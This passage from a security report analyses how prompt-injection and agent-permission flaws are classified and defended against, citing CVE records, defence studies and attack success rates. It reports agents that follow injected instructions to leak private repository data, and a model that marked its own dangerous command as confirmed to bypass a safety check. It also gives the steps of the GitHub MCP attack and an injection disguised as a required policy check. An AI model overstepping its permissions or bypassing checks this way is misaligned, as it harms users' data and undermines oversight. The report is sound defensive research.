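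| CVE-2026-44717 | MCP Calculate Server | Unchecked expression → the server runs it as code | CWE-94, CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-77931 | MoviePilot | Instructions in outside content → the model calls a command tool → a safety check fails → commands run on the host | CWE-1427 |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Crafted prompt → one tool passes a setting to another → code runs without human approval | CWE-1427 |
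| CVE-2026-44688 | Eclipse Theia | Instructions in file or folder names → data leaks through an image, or commands run | CWE-1427, CWE-829 |
| CVE-2026-46580 | Eclipse Theia | Instructions in prompt template files → the same two outcomes | CWE-829, CWE-1427 |

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and track problems as "issues", some of them private. According to the summary that CIRCL reproduces for CVE-2024-3303, an attacker could use prompt injection to exfiltrate the contents of a private issue. Like Microsoft's record for EchoLeak, the summary names the flaw after the injection and doesn't mention the exfiltration channel.

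Amazon's record has more detail but the same kind of label, with prompt injection as its only weakness type. According to its description, however, the attacker got past the step where a person approves code before it runs. This is a failure of tool permission, which a programmer can fix without improving the model.

The security firm VulnCheck, acting as the CNA, assigned one CVE ID to an exploit chain in MoviePilot that included at least two flaws that could have received separate IDs. MoviePilot's assistant had a tool that could run any system command, and the model could bypass the check on dangerous commands by marking its own request as confirmed. The developers could fix these flaws separately, by restricting the tool or by no longer letting the model confirm its own requests, and either change might block the attack.

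The Eclipse Foundation did split its case into two CVE records. Theia is its platform for building programming tools, and before version 1.71.0 its AI assistant could pick up hostile instructions from a downloaded project in two ways. The instructions could be in the names of files and folders, which the assistant read as part of its prompt, or in template files that Theia loaded automatically and could replace the assistant's system instructions. Piotr Ryciak received credit for both vulnerabilities, and the foundation published the two records within minutes of each other on 18 June 2026.

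This split follows the places where an attacker's text can enter. The two flaws can also be fixed independently, since Theia's developers could stop loading the templates and still leave the file names as a way in. But both records use identical words for the rest of the attack, in which the flaw combined with other AI chat features to allow data theft through Markdown images or the execution of commands. The foundation gave each source of injected content its own ID, but neither description cites one for those shared features. Splitting EchoLeak into a filter flaw and a relay flaw would instead assign IDs to parts of the attack other than the source of the injected content.

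The choice of weakness type also varies within one company. Microsoft has filed EchoLeak only under broader types, although CWE-1427 was already available. In August 2026 it used CWE-1427 for a spoofing flaw in Edge for iOS. A search for only CWE-1427 would find the Edge flaw and miss EchoLeak.

### Studies of the records

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) covers 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026 and that mentioned components related to language models. The advisories used 99 CWE types. The most frequent was CWE-94 (code injection), which appeared 24 times, followed by CWE-77 (command injection) and CWE-502 (unsafe handling of stored data objects), which appeared 22 times each. The researchers found no weakness class specific to language models.

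That result is good evidence about how flaws are labeled but weaker evidence about what the flaws are. CWE-1427 was only a few months old at the start of the period, so an advisory's author could easily have chosen an older, more familiar type. The Microsoft records suggest that this happens.

Shifat and colleagues then took a random sample of 100 advisories, and two people independently labelled them using OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. The two agreed well. They assigned several risks to 37 of the 100 advisories. Prompt injection appeared in 18, ten of which also involved excessive agency, meaning that the application had more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needed. Seven advisories combined prompt injection, excessive agency and improper handling of the model's output. GitHub's format has no field for this information, so a person has to read the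 text to learn that a code injection flaw was the last step of a chain that started with a prompt.

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) counted the vulnerabilities that require a model's participation in the attack. They gathered 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source AI components, and five security researchers traced the path from the attacker's input to the harm. Of these vulnerabilities, 116 were related to language models, and only 41 required the model to take part. For example, they excluded a flaw that lets an attacker run code by supplying a corrupted model file, because the model never has to produce any output.

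About two thirds of the 41 fell under four injection and execution types: CWE-94, CWE-89, CWE-74 and CWE-77. The researchers also sorted the 41 by what the model did. In 20 cases it generated code or expressions that the program ran, in seven it wrote database queries, and in seven it chose tools or filled in their arguments. Only four involved unsafe display of the model's output, the category closest to EchoLeak's image.

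The low number probably doesn't mean that data theft through images is rare. Ma and colleagues took their components from the open-source targets of a bug bounty platform, which excluded hosted products such as Copilot, and they left out cases without enough evidence. Their finding applies best to developer libraries, where a model's output often goes straight into something that runs it.

The two studies are compatible. In both, CNAs and advisory authors mostly used weakness types that predate language models. Ma and colleagues add that the mix is different once ordinary bugs in AI software are set aside. They also warn that this sorting can't be reliably automated, because existing records don't show whether a model was involved. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into non-AI, AI supply chain and adversarial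 AI, so this warning is a reason for caution about its results.

### Guidance in draft

The CVE Program has known since at least January 2025 that CNAs need more help with AI cases. Minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the body that approves the rules, show that its AI Working Group was drafting a document on assignment on 8 January. The group also asked its members in which specific cases they would assign an ID. Two weeks later, the Board heard that the survey had produced "surprisingly mixed results". If members of the expert group disagree about such cases, different CNAs are likely to count similar chains differently.

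By 1 October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations releasing AI-enabled products, covering topics such as prompt injection and the unsafe loading of model files. It was meant to clarify when flaws in AI systems should get CVE IDs. According to the CVE Board's minutes for that day, the group emphasised that most issues arise in the applications of models rather than in the models themselves. The Board discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and the need for precise guidance on how vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits differ. There was broad support for adding case studies to the CVE website. The playbook does not appear to have been published as of early December 2026.

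Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post from a security company, gives a second-hand account of one of the group's early conclusions. It says the group suggested that prompt injections that amount to bypassing a detector should generally not get a CVE ID, but that those that produce a classic security weakness, such as exposure of personal data, could get one. This is close to rule 4.1.6, whose wording on detection bypass the CVE Program clarified in August 2026. Under this approach, EchoLeak would get no ID for bypassing the classifier and at least one for the data theft.

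On 30 July 2026, the CVE Program (2026) held an online forum on AI-enabled vulnerability discovery. One panellist, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys, argued that CVE information should better show exploit paths and the relationships between vulnerabilities when these affect real-world risk. The forum reached no clear consensus on broader changes to the programme.

CNAs could do some of this under the existing rules. Rule 4.1.14 recommends that they explain how related CVE IDs, fixes and assignment decisions fit together when that would clarify a case, which they may do in the description or the references. But a CNA can link to a stage of a chain only if that stage has an ID. In Theia's case, the Eclipse Foundation could have linked its two records, but readers would still have had no identifier for the image rendering that both attacks used.

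## Injected content and the model's compliance

A third CVE ID for the prompt injection in EchoLeak would be hard to defend because nobody can say what fixing the injection would involve. This is partly because "prompt injection" covers two stages, the injected content and the model's compliance with it.

An attacker can usually plant the text through ordinary use of the system. Anyone may email Dana's bakery, and the mail system worked as intended when it delivered the burglar's price list. Sometimes software does let in text that it should have kept out, as when Eclipse Theia loaded template files from a downloaded project. But a mail assistant has to read mail from strangers to be of much use to Dana.

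In Dana's case, the model failed by treating the hidden paragraph as if Dana had typed it. This can happen without an attacker. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe "accidental" injections, in which an assistant carries out an instruction that the sender meant for a human reader. They also point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars to a particular account is harmless when the user types it but can be an attack when it appears in a document. A model therefore can't judge such a request correctly without knowing where it came from.

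### Why nothing works like a parameterised query

Models follow injected instructions because developers train them to follow instructions. That training lets a user give a model a new task just by describing it, and Microsoft traces indirect prompt injection to the same ability.

Programmers fix SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which they give the database a command with a blank in it and supply the visitor's text separately. The database works out what the command means without looking at that text. If a visitor types a database command into a shop's search box, the database just searches for a product with that name.

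David C argues that this repair works because a database already handles commands and data differently, so the programmer only has to keep them apart. A language model makes no such distinction. It processes Dana's request and the burglar's price list in the same calculation, and any token in either can affect the next word of the answer.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would leave a problem that databases don't have. A document has to influence its own summary, and sometimes the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web page with an instruction to click here for a basketball score, which an assistant looking for that score should follow. Something has to decide which instructions in a page serve the user's request, and in today's assistants the model does.

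David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only reduce the risk from a language model.

This may not hold for every future model. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called prevention "impossible in the general case". A reader replied that the paper Schneier linked to was about jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules, and that other model designs might separate trusted from untrusted text. The reader has a point, and David C's argument is also about current models, which read everything as one stream.

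Developers have tried marking untrusted text, detecting injections before the model reads them, and training the model to rank instructions by source.

### Marking untrusted text

Hines and colleagues, at Microsoft, call their marking method Spotlighting. It changes the outside text in some visible way and adds an explanation to the system prompt, telling the model never to obey anything that carries the mark. They tried three versions:

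- Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the document.
- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the mark runs all the way through.
- Encoding rewrites the whole document in a code such as base64, which strong models can read.

In one test, the researchers generated 1,000 documents, each containing an injection that told the model to forget its instructions and reply with a single keyword. They gave the documents to three OpenAI models to summarise or answer questions about, and counted how often the models replied with the keyword.

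Without any defence, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the injected instructions in more than half of the summaries. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document made almost no difference. Delimiting halved the rate, and datamarking cut it to about 3%. When answering questions, however, the model still followed 8% of the injections with datamarking. The paper's headline figure, below 2%, depends on encoding.

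GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes when decoding encoded text and did much worse on its ordinary tasks, while GPT-4 handled the encoding well. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the strongest models and datamarking for the others. They advise against delimiting, since an attacker who learns the symbols can add them to the injected text. Microsoft has since described a version of delimiting with randomised symbols, which makes this harder.

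The test was easy to score, but it used one simple kind of attack. Aim's email to Copilot, by contrast, didn't tell anyone to forget their instructions. There is also some doubt about why marking works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version for Google's Gemini that inserts a marker every eight characters in an email's sender, subject and body. The researchers found that it worked mainly by disrupting how the injected phrases split into tokens, and expected it to be weaker in some languages. If that's right, the model may not have learned much about which text to trust.

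### Detecting injections

Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a classifier that checks outside text for injections. Microsoft trains it on known techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. Developers can buy it for their own applications, which must then block the text it flags or defend against it in some other way. Alerts can also go to a company's security team, who can compare them with other signs of an attack.

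Microsoft's account of Prompt Shields gives no detection rate, so the evidence of how well classifiers work comes from similar products. David C is wary of any method that looks for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A trained classifier should do better than a list of phrases, but it also learns from past attacks. Under the CVE rules on imperfect detection, an injection that merely gets past a classifier would not normally get a CVE ID.

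### Ranking instructions by source

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to change the model itself. They ranked the developer's system message highest, then the user's messages, then the model's own output, and finally tool results. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one.

"The Instruction Hierarchy" (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of example. The first kind splits a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and places them at different privilege levels, such as the system and user messages. The model is rewarded for following all of them. The second kind contains conflicting instructions, and the model is trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-privilege one.

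The researchers treated injections in web pages more strictly, assuming that the model should ignore every instruction it found there. They trained a second model to write injections that would confuse the first. They left other tools out of the training to test whether the model would also resist injections from them.

Resistance to attempts to extract the system prompt improved by 63%, and resistance to jailbreaks, which the training left out, improved by more than 30%. Neither figure measures the kind of attack that Aim used on Copilot. The trained model also refused some harmless requests. Wallace and colleagues note that a model could avoid injections by never following lower-level instructions, but that this would make it much worse at following instructions in general.

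*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a method with five levels of instruction priority, while earlier published methods had only three or four.

Ranking messages by their labels works only if the labels are right, and the integrator's software attaches them. If it puts a stranger's text under a privileged label, training the model to follow the ranking makes things worse, because the model has learned to give that label more weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) discusses this risk and an attack called ChatInject, in which the attacker fakes the markers of a privileged message inside a tool's output. The paper also argues that models learn a ranking without special training, because much of their training text consists of conversations in which the assistant nearly always does what the system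 prompt asks.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Most published tests of these defences, including the one by Hines and colleagues, use a fixed set of attacks. A real attacker can see an attack fail and change it.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences against attacks adapted to each one. A person or a program wrote an injection, checked how the defended model responded, and revised the text over many rounds. One program used a language model to suggest variations on earlier attempts and kept the promising ones. Another trained a model to write better attacks. The researchers also ran a contest with more than 500 people.

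The researchers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. They tested the Spotlighting defence on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, where the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% with the benchmark's own fixed attacks to above 95% with adapted ones. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. In one successful attack, the injected text presented the attacker's request as a routine check that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead.

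Classifiers did little better. The researchers tested four, and adapted attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Many of the successful injections read like ordinary office notes, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of real mail. Ravia saw the same difficulty in Copilot's classifier. The researchers did not test Prompt Shields, but nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that it avoids this problem.

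These figures are closer to a worst case than to what a typical user faces. The researchers assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, and the program that attacked the classifiers could see their confidence scores. At least two of the twelve defences were built mainly against jailbreaks, so their results are less relevant to data theft. The version of Spotlighting that the paper describes also used delimiters of a kind Hines and colleagues advise against, so its result is weaker evidence about datamarking and encoding.

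Still, the study is a good reason to distrust a low attack success rate from a fixed test. In the scenarios where the researchers compared them, the search program succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants collectively succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues still think classifiers are useful because they block unsophisticated attacks. An attacker who has to practise on a live system may also leave traces, so David C recommends logging failed tool calls.

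### Success rates in 2026

Newer models resist injections much better than those from 2023 and 2024, though how much better depends on who is attacking and how often they can try.

The security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. Participants had to take over an agent without the user noticing (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*). Aim's email also avoided notice, by keeping itself out of Copilot's sources. About 3% of the contest attempts succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026).

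Opus 4.5 looks much weaker in a different Gray Swan test, which used only very strong attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time.

Developers now publish such figures in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes several. In one test, Gray Swan ran 37 scenarios using 1,804 attacks from its contests, chosen because they worked on many models. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

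In July, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on this benchmark, which Schneier on Security quoted as evidence of progress. By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the safeguards that were switched on during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole difference.

The same card reports far worse results against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its failures. A new version of Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts at each of them. Anthropic ran the test with and without its probes, which check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. The table shows the results with the models' extended reasoning on.

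| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Scenarios with a success, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios with a success, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

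With the probes in place, most attempts failed, but an attacker given 200 tries still succeeded at least once in nearly every scenario. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because real attackers usually don't know the exact set-up they are attacking and risk detection if they keep trying. That argument is reasonable for an agent that one company runs privately, but less convincing for a product that anyone can subscribe to and practise on.

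These results also affect how to interpret earlier tests in which no attack succeeded. In February 2026, attackers failed on all 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, VentureBeat reported. Shade later succeeded on 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, and the new version of Shade succeeded on 90.9% against Opus 5. Opus 5 is more resistant than Opus 4.8 on the fixed benchmark, so the attacker's improvement probably explains most of the rise.

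Models have become better at resisting injected content during computer use, in which they operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard. A single attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. In September, attackers succeeded on 0.07% of attempts against Fable 5.1, in two of 14 scenarios. The Decoder reported a rate of zero for Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. Anthropic reused attacks written against the older Opus 4.7 in its September browser tests. If the July test of Opus 5 did the same, its zero rate is weaker evidence than the computer-use results.

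These figures don't contradict the Trajectory Labs result for Claude Code in auto mode, because that test allowed only ten attempts per scenario on average and auto mode's filter can stop an attack after the model has complied. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's results in OpenAI's tests also depended on the setting, with low failure rates when the attack came directly through the chat and higher ones when it came through tools and outside content.

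Anthropic released a newer model, Fable 5.2, in November 2026, so the Fable 5.1 figures already describe an older product.

### A defect or a property

This evidence can be read as showing that a model that obeys a stranger's email is defective, and that the defect deserves its own record. The best argument for this is the gap between companies. If attacks succeed against Fable 5.1 1% of the time after 15 attempts, and the same attacks succeed against most rivals at least 24% of the time, it is hard to call the higher rates unavoidable.

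On this reading, a researcher could report an email whose instructions an assistant followed, without showing that any data leaked. The report would go to the company whose product followed the instructions, though a model provider and an integrator could each say the other was that company. The CVE Record would name a product and, where possible, a version.

It is harder to say when such a flaw would be fixed. Blocking the reported email wouldn't be enough, because a reworded one might work. The company could promise to keep the attack success rate below some limit in an agreed test, but the rate against Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% when the test changed, and the new Shade attacker raised it above 90%. A flaw could therefore count as fixed in July and open again in September, even if the company had not changed the model.

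The other reading is that all current language models sometimes comply with injected instructions, and developers have to design around this. David C holds this view, and Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an inherent risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. On this reading, researchers report the component that let the compliance cause harm, such as Copilot's hyperlink filter or the Teams image service, to the company that owns it, and don't report the compliance by itself.

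"Fixed" then means that a particular harm can't happen whatever the model writes. An engineer can check that, for example by confirming the chat window doesn't load images from unknown sites. But the assistant may still follow instructions in the next email. David C adds that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

Microsoft compares its approach to the protections that stop memory bugs from becoming working attacks. The comparison supports its case less than it appears to, because software companies still record and patch the memory bugs. They can do so because each bug has a location in the code, whereas nobody can identify the part of a model that made it follow the instructions in Aim's email.

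For that reason, the second reading seems to fit individual injections better. Its drawback is that CVE records would not help a customer choose between an assistant that follows injected instructions 1% of the time and one that follows them 40% of the time. Published attack success rates are more useful, provided an outside firm runs the same test on every product.

Some failures are product defects on either reading, because a developer can find the mistake and correct it. If an integrator's software files a stranger's text under a privileged label, the integrator can change the label. Another example is in Fable 5.1's results on the new Shade test, where Anthropic's safety classifiers sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came from a response by that older model. None of the attacks worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.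 Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact, and a tester could rerun the same attacks to check the result.

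## Tool permissions: the confused deputy and excessive agency

An assistant that follows an attacker's instructions can only do harm with the access it already has. Programmers encountered this problem long before language models, in a program that worked exactly as intended.

### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and wrote them to a file there, so Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files anywhere in SYSX.

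Customers could also ask the compiler for debugging output and name a file to receive it. One customer named the billing file, which was in SYSX too. The customer wasn't allowed to write to SYSX, but the compiler was, so the operating system let it overwrite Tymshare's billing records.

Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had to be able to write in other directories, because customers had good reasons to name them. A check for the billing file's name would have left the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. The code was correct until someone other than its author added the permission. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both Tymshare and the customer, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file.

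Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a customer without a capability for the billing file could not direct output there.

### How far the analogy goes

The burglar can't read Dana's mailbox, but the assistant can, and the mail server receives only Dana's credentials. As at Tymshare, the problem starts with a permission broader than one job requires. A blacklist of sensitive messages wouldn't help much, because Dana might one day want the assistant to find the alarm code.

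The analogy is weaker on who made the request. At Tymshare, a real customer who was entitled to ask for debugging output did so, and the compiler's only mistake was using the wrong authority. Dana's assistant mistook text in the price list for a request from Dana, and used the right authority for such a request. Tymshare's first repair would therefore not help here, because an assistant that had to declare whose authority it was using would declare Dana's.

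Capabilities would work better because the attacker has no capability that grants access to the old mail, and so can't pass one to the assistant. But the software would have to identify the price list as the source of the request, and it can't do that reliably once the model has read everything as one sequence. A fix along Hardy's lines has to set the assistant's permissions before the model reads the incoming mail, or check each action against something that mail can't change.

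The Common Weakness Enumeration lists the confused deputy as CWE-441. According to GCVE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, a copy of MITRE's entry, a product has this weakness if it forwards a request to an outside system without sufficiently preserving the request's original source. MITRE considers it a vulnerability only if the product and the requester have different access, the attacker can't reach the target directly, and the attacker can create a request that the product isn't meant to forward for the requester.

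The theft from Dana meets these conditions, and the Teams relay in EchoLeak arguably does too. As a fix, MITRE suggests passing the identity of whoever started the transaction through to the target. For the mail assistant, that identity would still be Dana's, because the software doesn't record which sentence prompted the model to search.

CWE-441, the confused deputy entry, is very broad. MITRE notes that one could argue most vulnerabilities that need an active attacker involve a confused deputy, including SQL injection, where the program already has permission to read the database. It advises people classifying flaws to look for a more specific entry first.

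### Excessive agency

OWASP's name for the permission problem is excessive agency. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines it as the vulnerability that enables damaging actions in response to a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output. The cause of the bad output doesn't matter, so the term also covers a model that deletes the wrong file without any attacker. OWASP gives three root causes, with examples:

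- Excessive functionality: a developer wants an agent to read documents but installs an extension that can also modify and delete them.
- Excessive permissions: an extension meant to read one user's files logs in with a privileged account that can open everybody's.
- Excessive autonomy: an extension deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

OWASP also describes a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but has a plugin that can send them. A hostile email makes it forward sensitive mail to an attacker. The developer could prevent this with a read-only plugin, a read-only login, or a rule that the user must press "send". None of these would have protected Dana's alarm code, because her assistant never sent an email. The excess in her set-up was the assistant's ability to search old mail.

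In December 2025, OWASP published a separate list of risks for agents, which TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarises. ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, covers agents that misuse legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, too much privilege or poisoned inputs. The document reader that can also delete files and the extension that deletes without asking would both fit there. ASI03, identity and privilege abuse, covers agents that unintentionally reuse, escalate or leak inherited access, which fits the extension with the privileged account. OWASP (2025) gives Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant, as its real-world example of ASI02, and leaked credentials for ASI03.

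MITRE puts excessive agency under a different weakness from the confused deputy (CWE-441). *CWE-250*, the entry for running with unnecessary privileges, lists "Excessive Agency" as an alternative term that covers functionality and permissions, but not autonomy, and might apply to several weaknesses. According to the entry, designers of AI agents might use components with more privileges than the user intends. For a tool with too much access, CWE-250 is usually a better label than CWE-441 because it identifies the excess privileges, which a developer can reduce.

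Excessive agency rose from eighth on OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications in 2023 to sixth in 2025. It is third in the August 2026 edition, behind prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### A public issue and a private repository

GitHub's MCP server lets an assistant work in a user's repositories. In May 2025, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security firm Invariant Labs showed how a stranger could use it to access private repositories. The firm's *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test account with one public repository, which held a Pacman game, and several private ones. The owner had connected the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, running Claude 4 Opus.

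1. The attacker files an issue on the public repository, as GitHub allows anyone to do. Its text contains instructions for an AI agent.
2. The owner asks the assistant to look at the repository's open issues.
3. The assistant reads the attacker's issue and follows it, reading files from the private repositories.
4. The assistant opens a pull request on the public repository and includes what it found, where anyone can read it.

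The leaked material included the names of private projects, the fictional owner's plan to move to South America, and a salary. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server could reach all this because it had the same access as the user's account. An access token, the credential a program presents to GitHub, can cover every repository the user owns. The owner was allowed to read the private files and to open a pull request on the public project, so a check of each call on its own would have approved them all. The harm came from moving data between repositories.

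By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but they give no figure.

Invariant calls this a "critical vulnerability" affecting the server, but also says that the server's code isn't flawed and that GitHub alone can't fix the problem with patches. *RBAC in a Bunny Costume*, a reply by flyingpenguin, attributes the problem to configuration. GitHub had for years offered fine-grained access tokens that users can limit to chosen repositories, and a token for only the Pacman repository would not have given access to the private ones.

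flyingpenguin is right about this theft. Invariant's answer is that token permissions are often too rigid, which is also true for a developer who wants help with public and private projects in the same afternoon. Invariant proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session and blocks any call that names another. The rule would have stopped the attack at step 3, but it would also stop an agent from copying a bug fix between two public projects. Invariant sells the software that enforces it.

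GitHub has since added two protections. That August, GitHub (2025) announced that the server would inspect tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as credentials. The inspection probably wouldn't have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad. In December, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode, in which the server returns an error if the assistant requests an issue in a public repository and the issue's author can't push changes to that repository. Lockdown mode would have stopped the attack at step 3, before the model read anything hostile. But it also blocks the assistant from reading bug reports written by ordinary users, so a maintainer can't use the assistant to sort them.

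OWASP lists the GitHub case under ASI04, agentic supply chain vulnerabilities. That seems odd, since Invariant stresses that the attack works even if every tool is trustworthy. ASI02 or ASI03 fits better.

### Reporting a permission flaw without an injection

A researcher can report a permission flaw without a working injection if the tool does more than its documentation describes, more than the user consented to, or more than the requester has a right to do. Each of these limits is an explicit or implicit security policy, so exceeding it can meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

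Lockdown mode in GitHub's MCP server had a flaw of this type. When several people shared one server, the software created its access checker with the first user's credentials and reused them for everyone after that, according to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026). The first user might not see the same private repositories as the second. A check could therefore return the wrong answer and pass an outsider's text to the second user's model as safe, according to Docker's *CVE-2026-48529*. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* recommends updating to version 1.1.2, which fixes the flaw.

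This is a confused deputy in Hardy's original sense, a program that held several people's authority and used the wrong person's. The eventual harm would still come from injected text, but a tester could demonstrate the flaw with two accounts and no hostile text. The flaw is also in a specific part of the code, and a specific version fixed it.

The table applies the test to this flaw and to others discussed so far.

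| Case | Limit exceeded | Reportable without an injection? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's document reader with access to everybody's files | Requester's rights | Yes |
| Lockdown mode checking with the first user's credentials | Documentation and requester's rights | Yes |
| MoviePilot's command tool, where the model could confirm its own request | User's consent | Yes, if the user expected to be asked |
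| Copilot retrieving strangers' email | None clearly | Doubtful, except as an insecure default |
| GitHub's server with a token for every repository | None | No. The user chose the grant. |

In the first three cases, the developer left out a check and can add it. In the GitHub demonstration, the server did what the token allowed, and the user or an administrator can narrow the token's permissions. A CVE Record for that token would mean expecting GitHub to fix something its customers control.

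Consent is the hardest part of the test to apply. Someone who clicks "Always Allow" may think they are letting an assistant read bug reports, not copy private files into a public project. Documentation is also unreliable, because a vendor could describe a tool so broadly that nothing it does exceeds the description. The CVE rule on insecure defaults limits this somewhat, since it also covers surprising behaviour. If GitHub's server had offered no option narrower than access to every repository, or had hidden that option, the case for a report would be much stronger.

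### Narrower access and approval

OWASP's first advice is to give an agent only the tools and permissions it needs. This adds no overhead at run time, but somebody has to predict what the agent will need. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tested several defences on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks, using Alibaba's Qwen3-max model. It also used AgentLAB, whose attacks unfold over many steps. ToolFilter, listed in the table, limits the agent to the tools a task seems to require.

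| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack (AgentDojo) | Successful attacks (AgentDojo) | Successful attacks (AgentLAB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 76.3% |
| ToolFilter | 48.3% | 1.5% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0.0% | 29.4% |

ToolFilter stopped most of the AgentDojo attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer ordinary tasks. ToolFilter can't stop an attack that uses a tool the task needs. If Dana asks an assistant to pay a bill, the payment tool has to be available, and an injected instruction may only have to change the account number.

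ToolFence, by Li and colleagues, ties authority to the user's request, which is close to what Hardy wanted. Before the agent reads any outside material, a separate model turns the request into a list of permitted actions, such as one payment of a given amount to a named recipient. Ordinary software then checks every tool call against the list. Injected text can still make the agent propose paying somebody else, but the recipient won't match the list. If the task needs a step that isn't on the list, an isolated model reviews the request and can add the step.

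ToolFence lost only two percentage points of ordinary performance on AgentDojo. In a timed subset of the tests, it took 1.63 times as long as an undefended agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. These are the designers' own results, and the attacks on AgentDojo came from six known templates. Section 4's evidence on adaptive attackers and the 29.4% on AgentLAB are both reasons to expect worse results in practice.

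Li and colleagues point out that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, so asking a person to approve every action can weaken the scrutiny that the prompts are meant to provide. Approval probably works best for rare and serious actions, such as payments, where a person might read the details.

### Tracking where data came from

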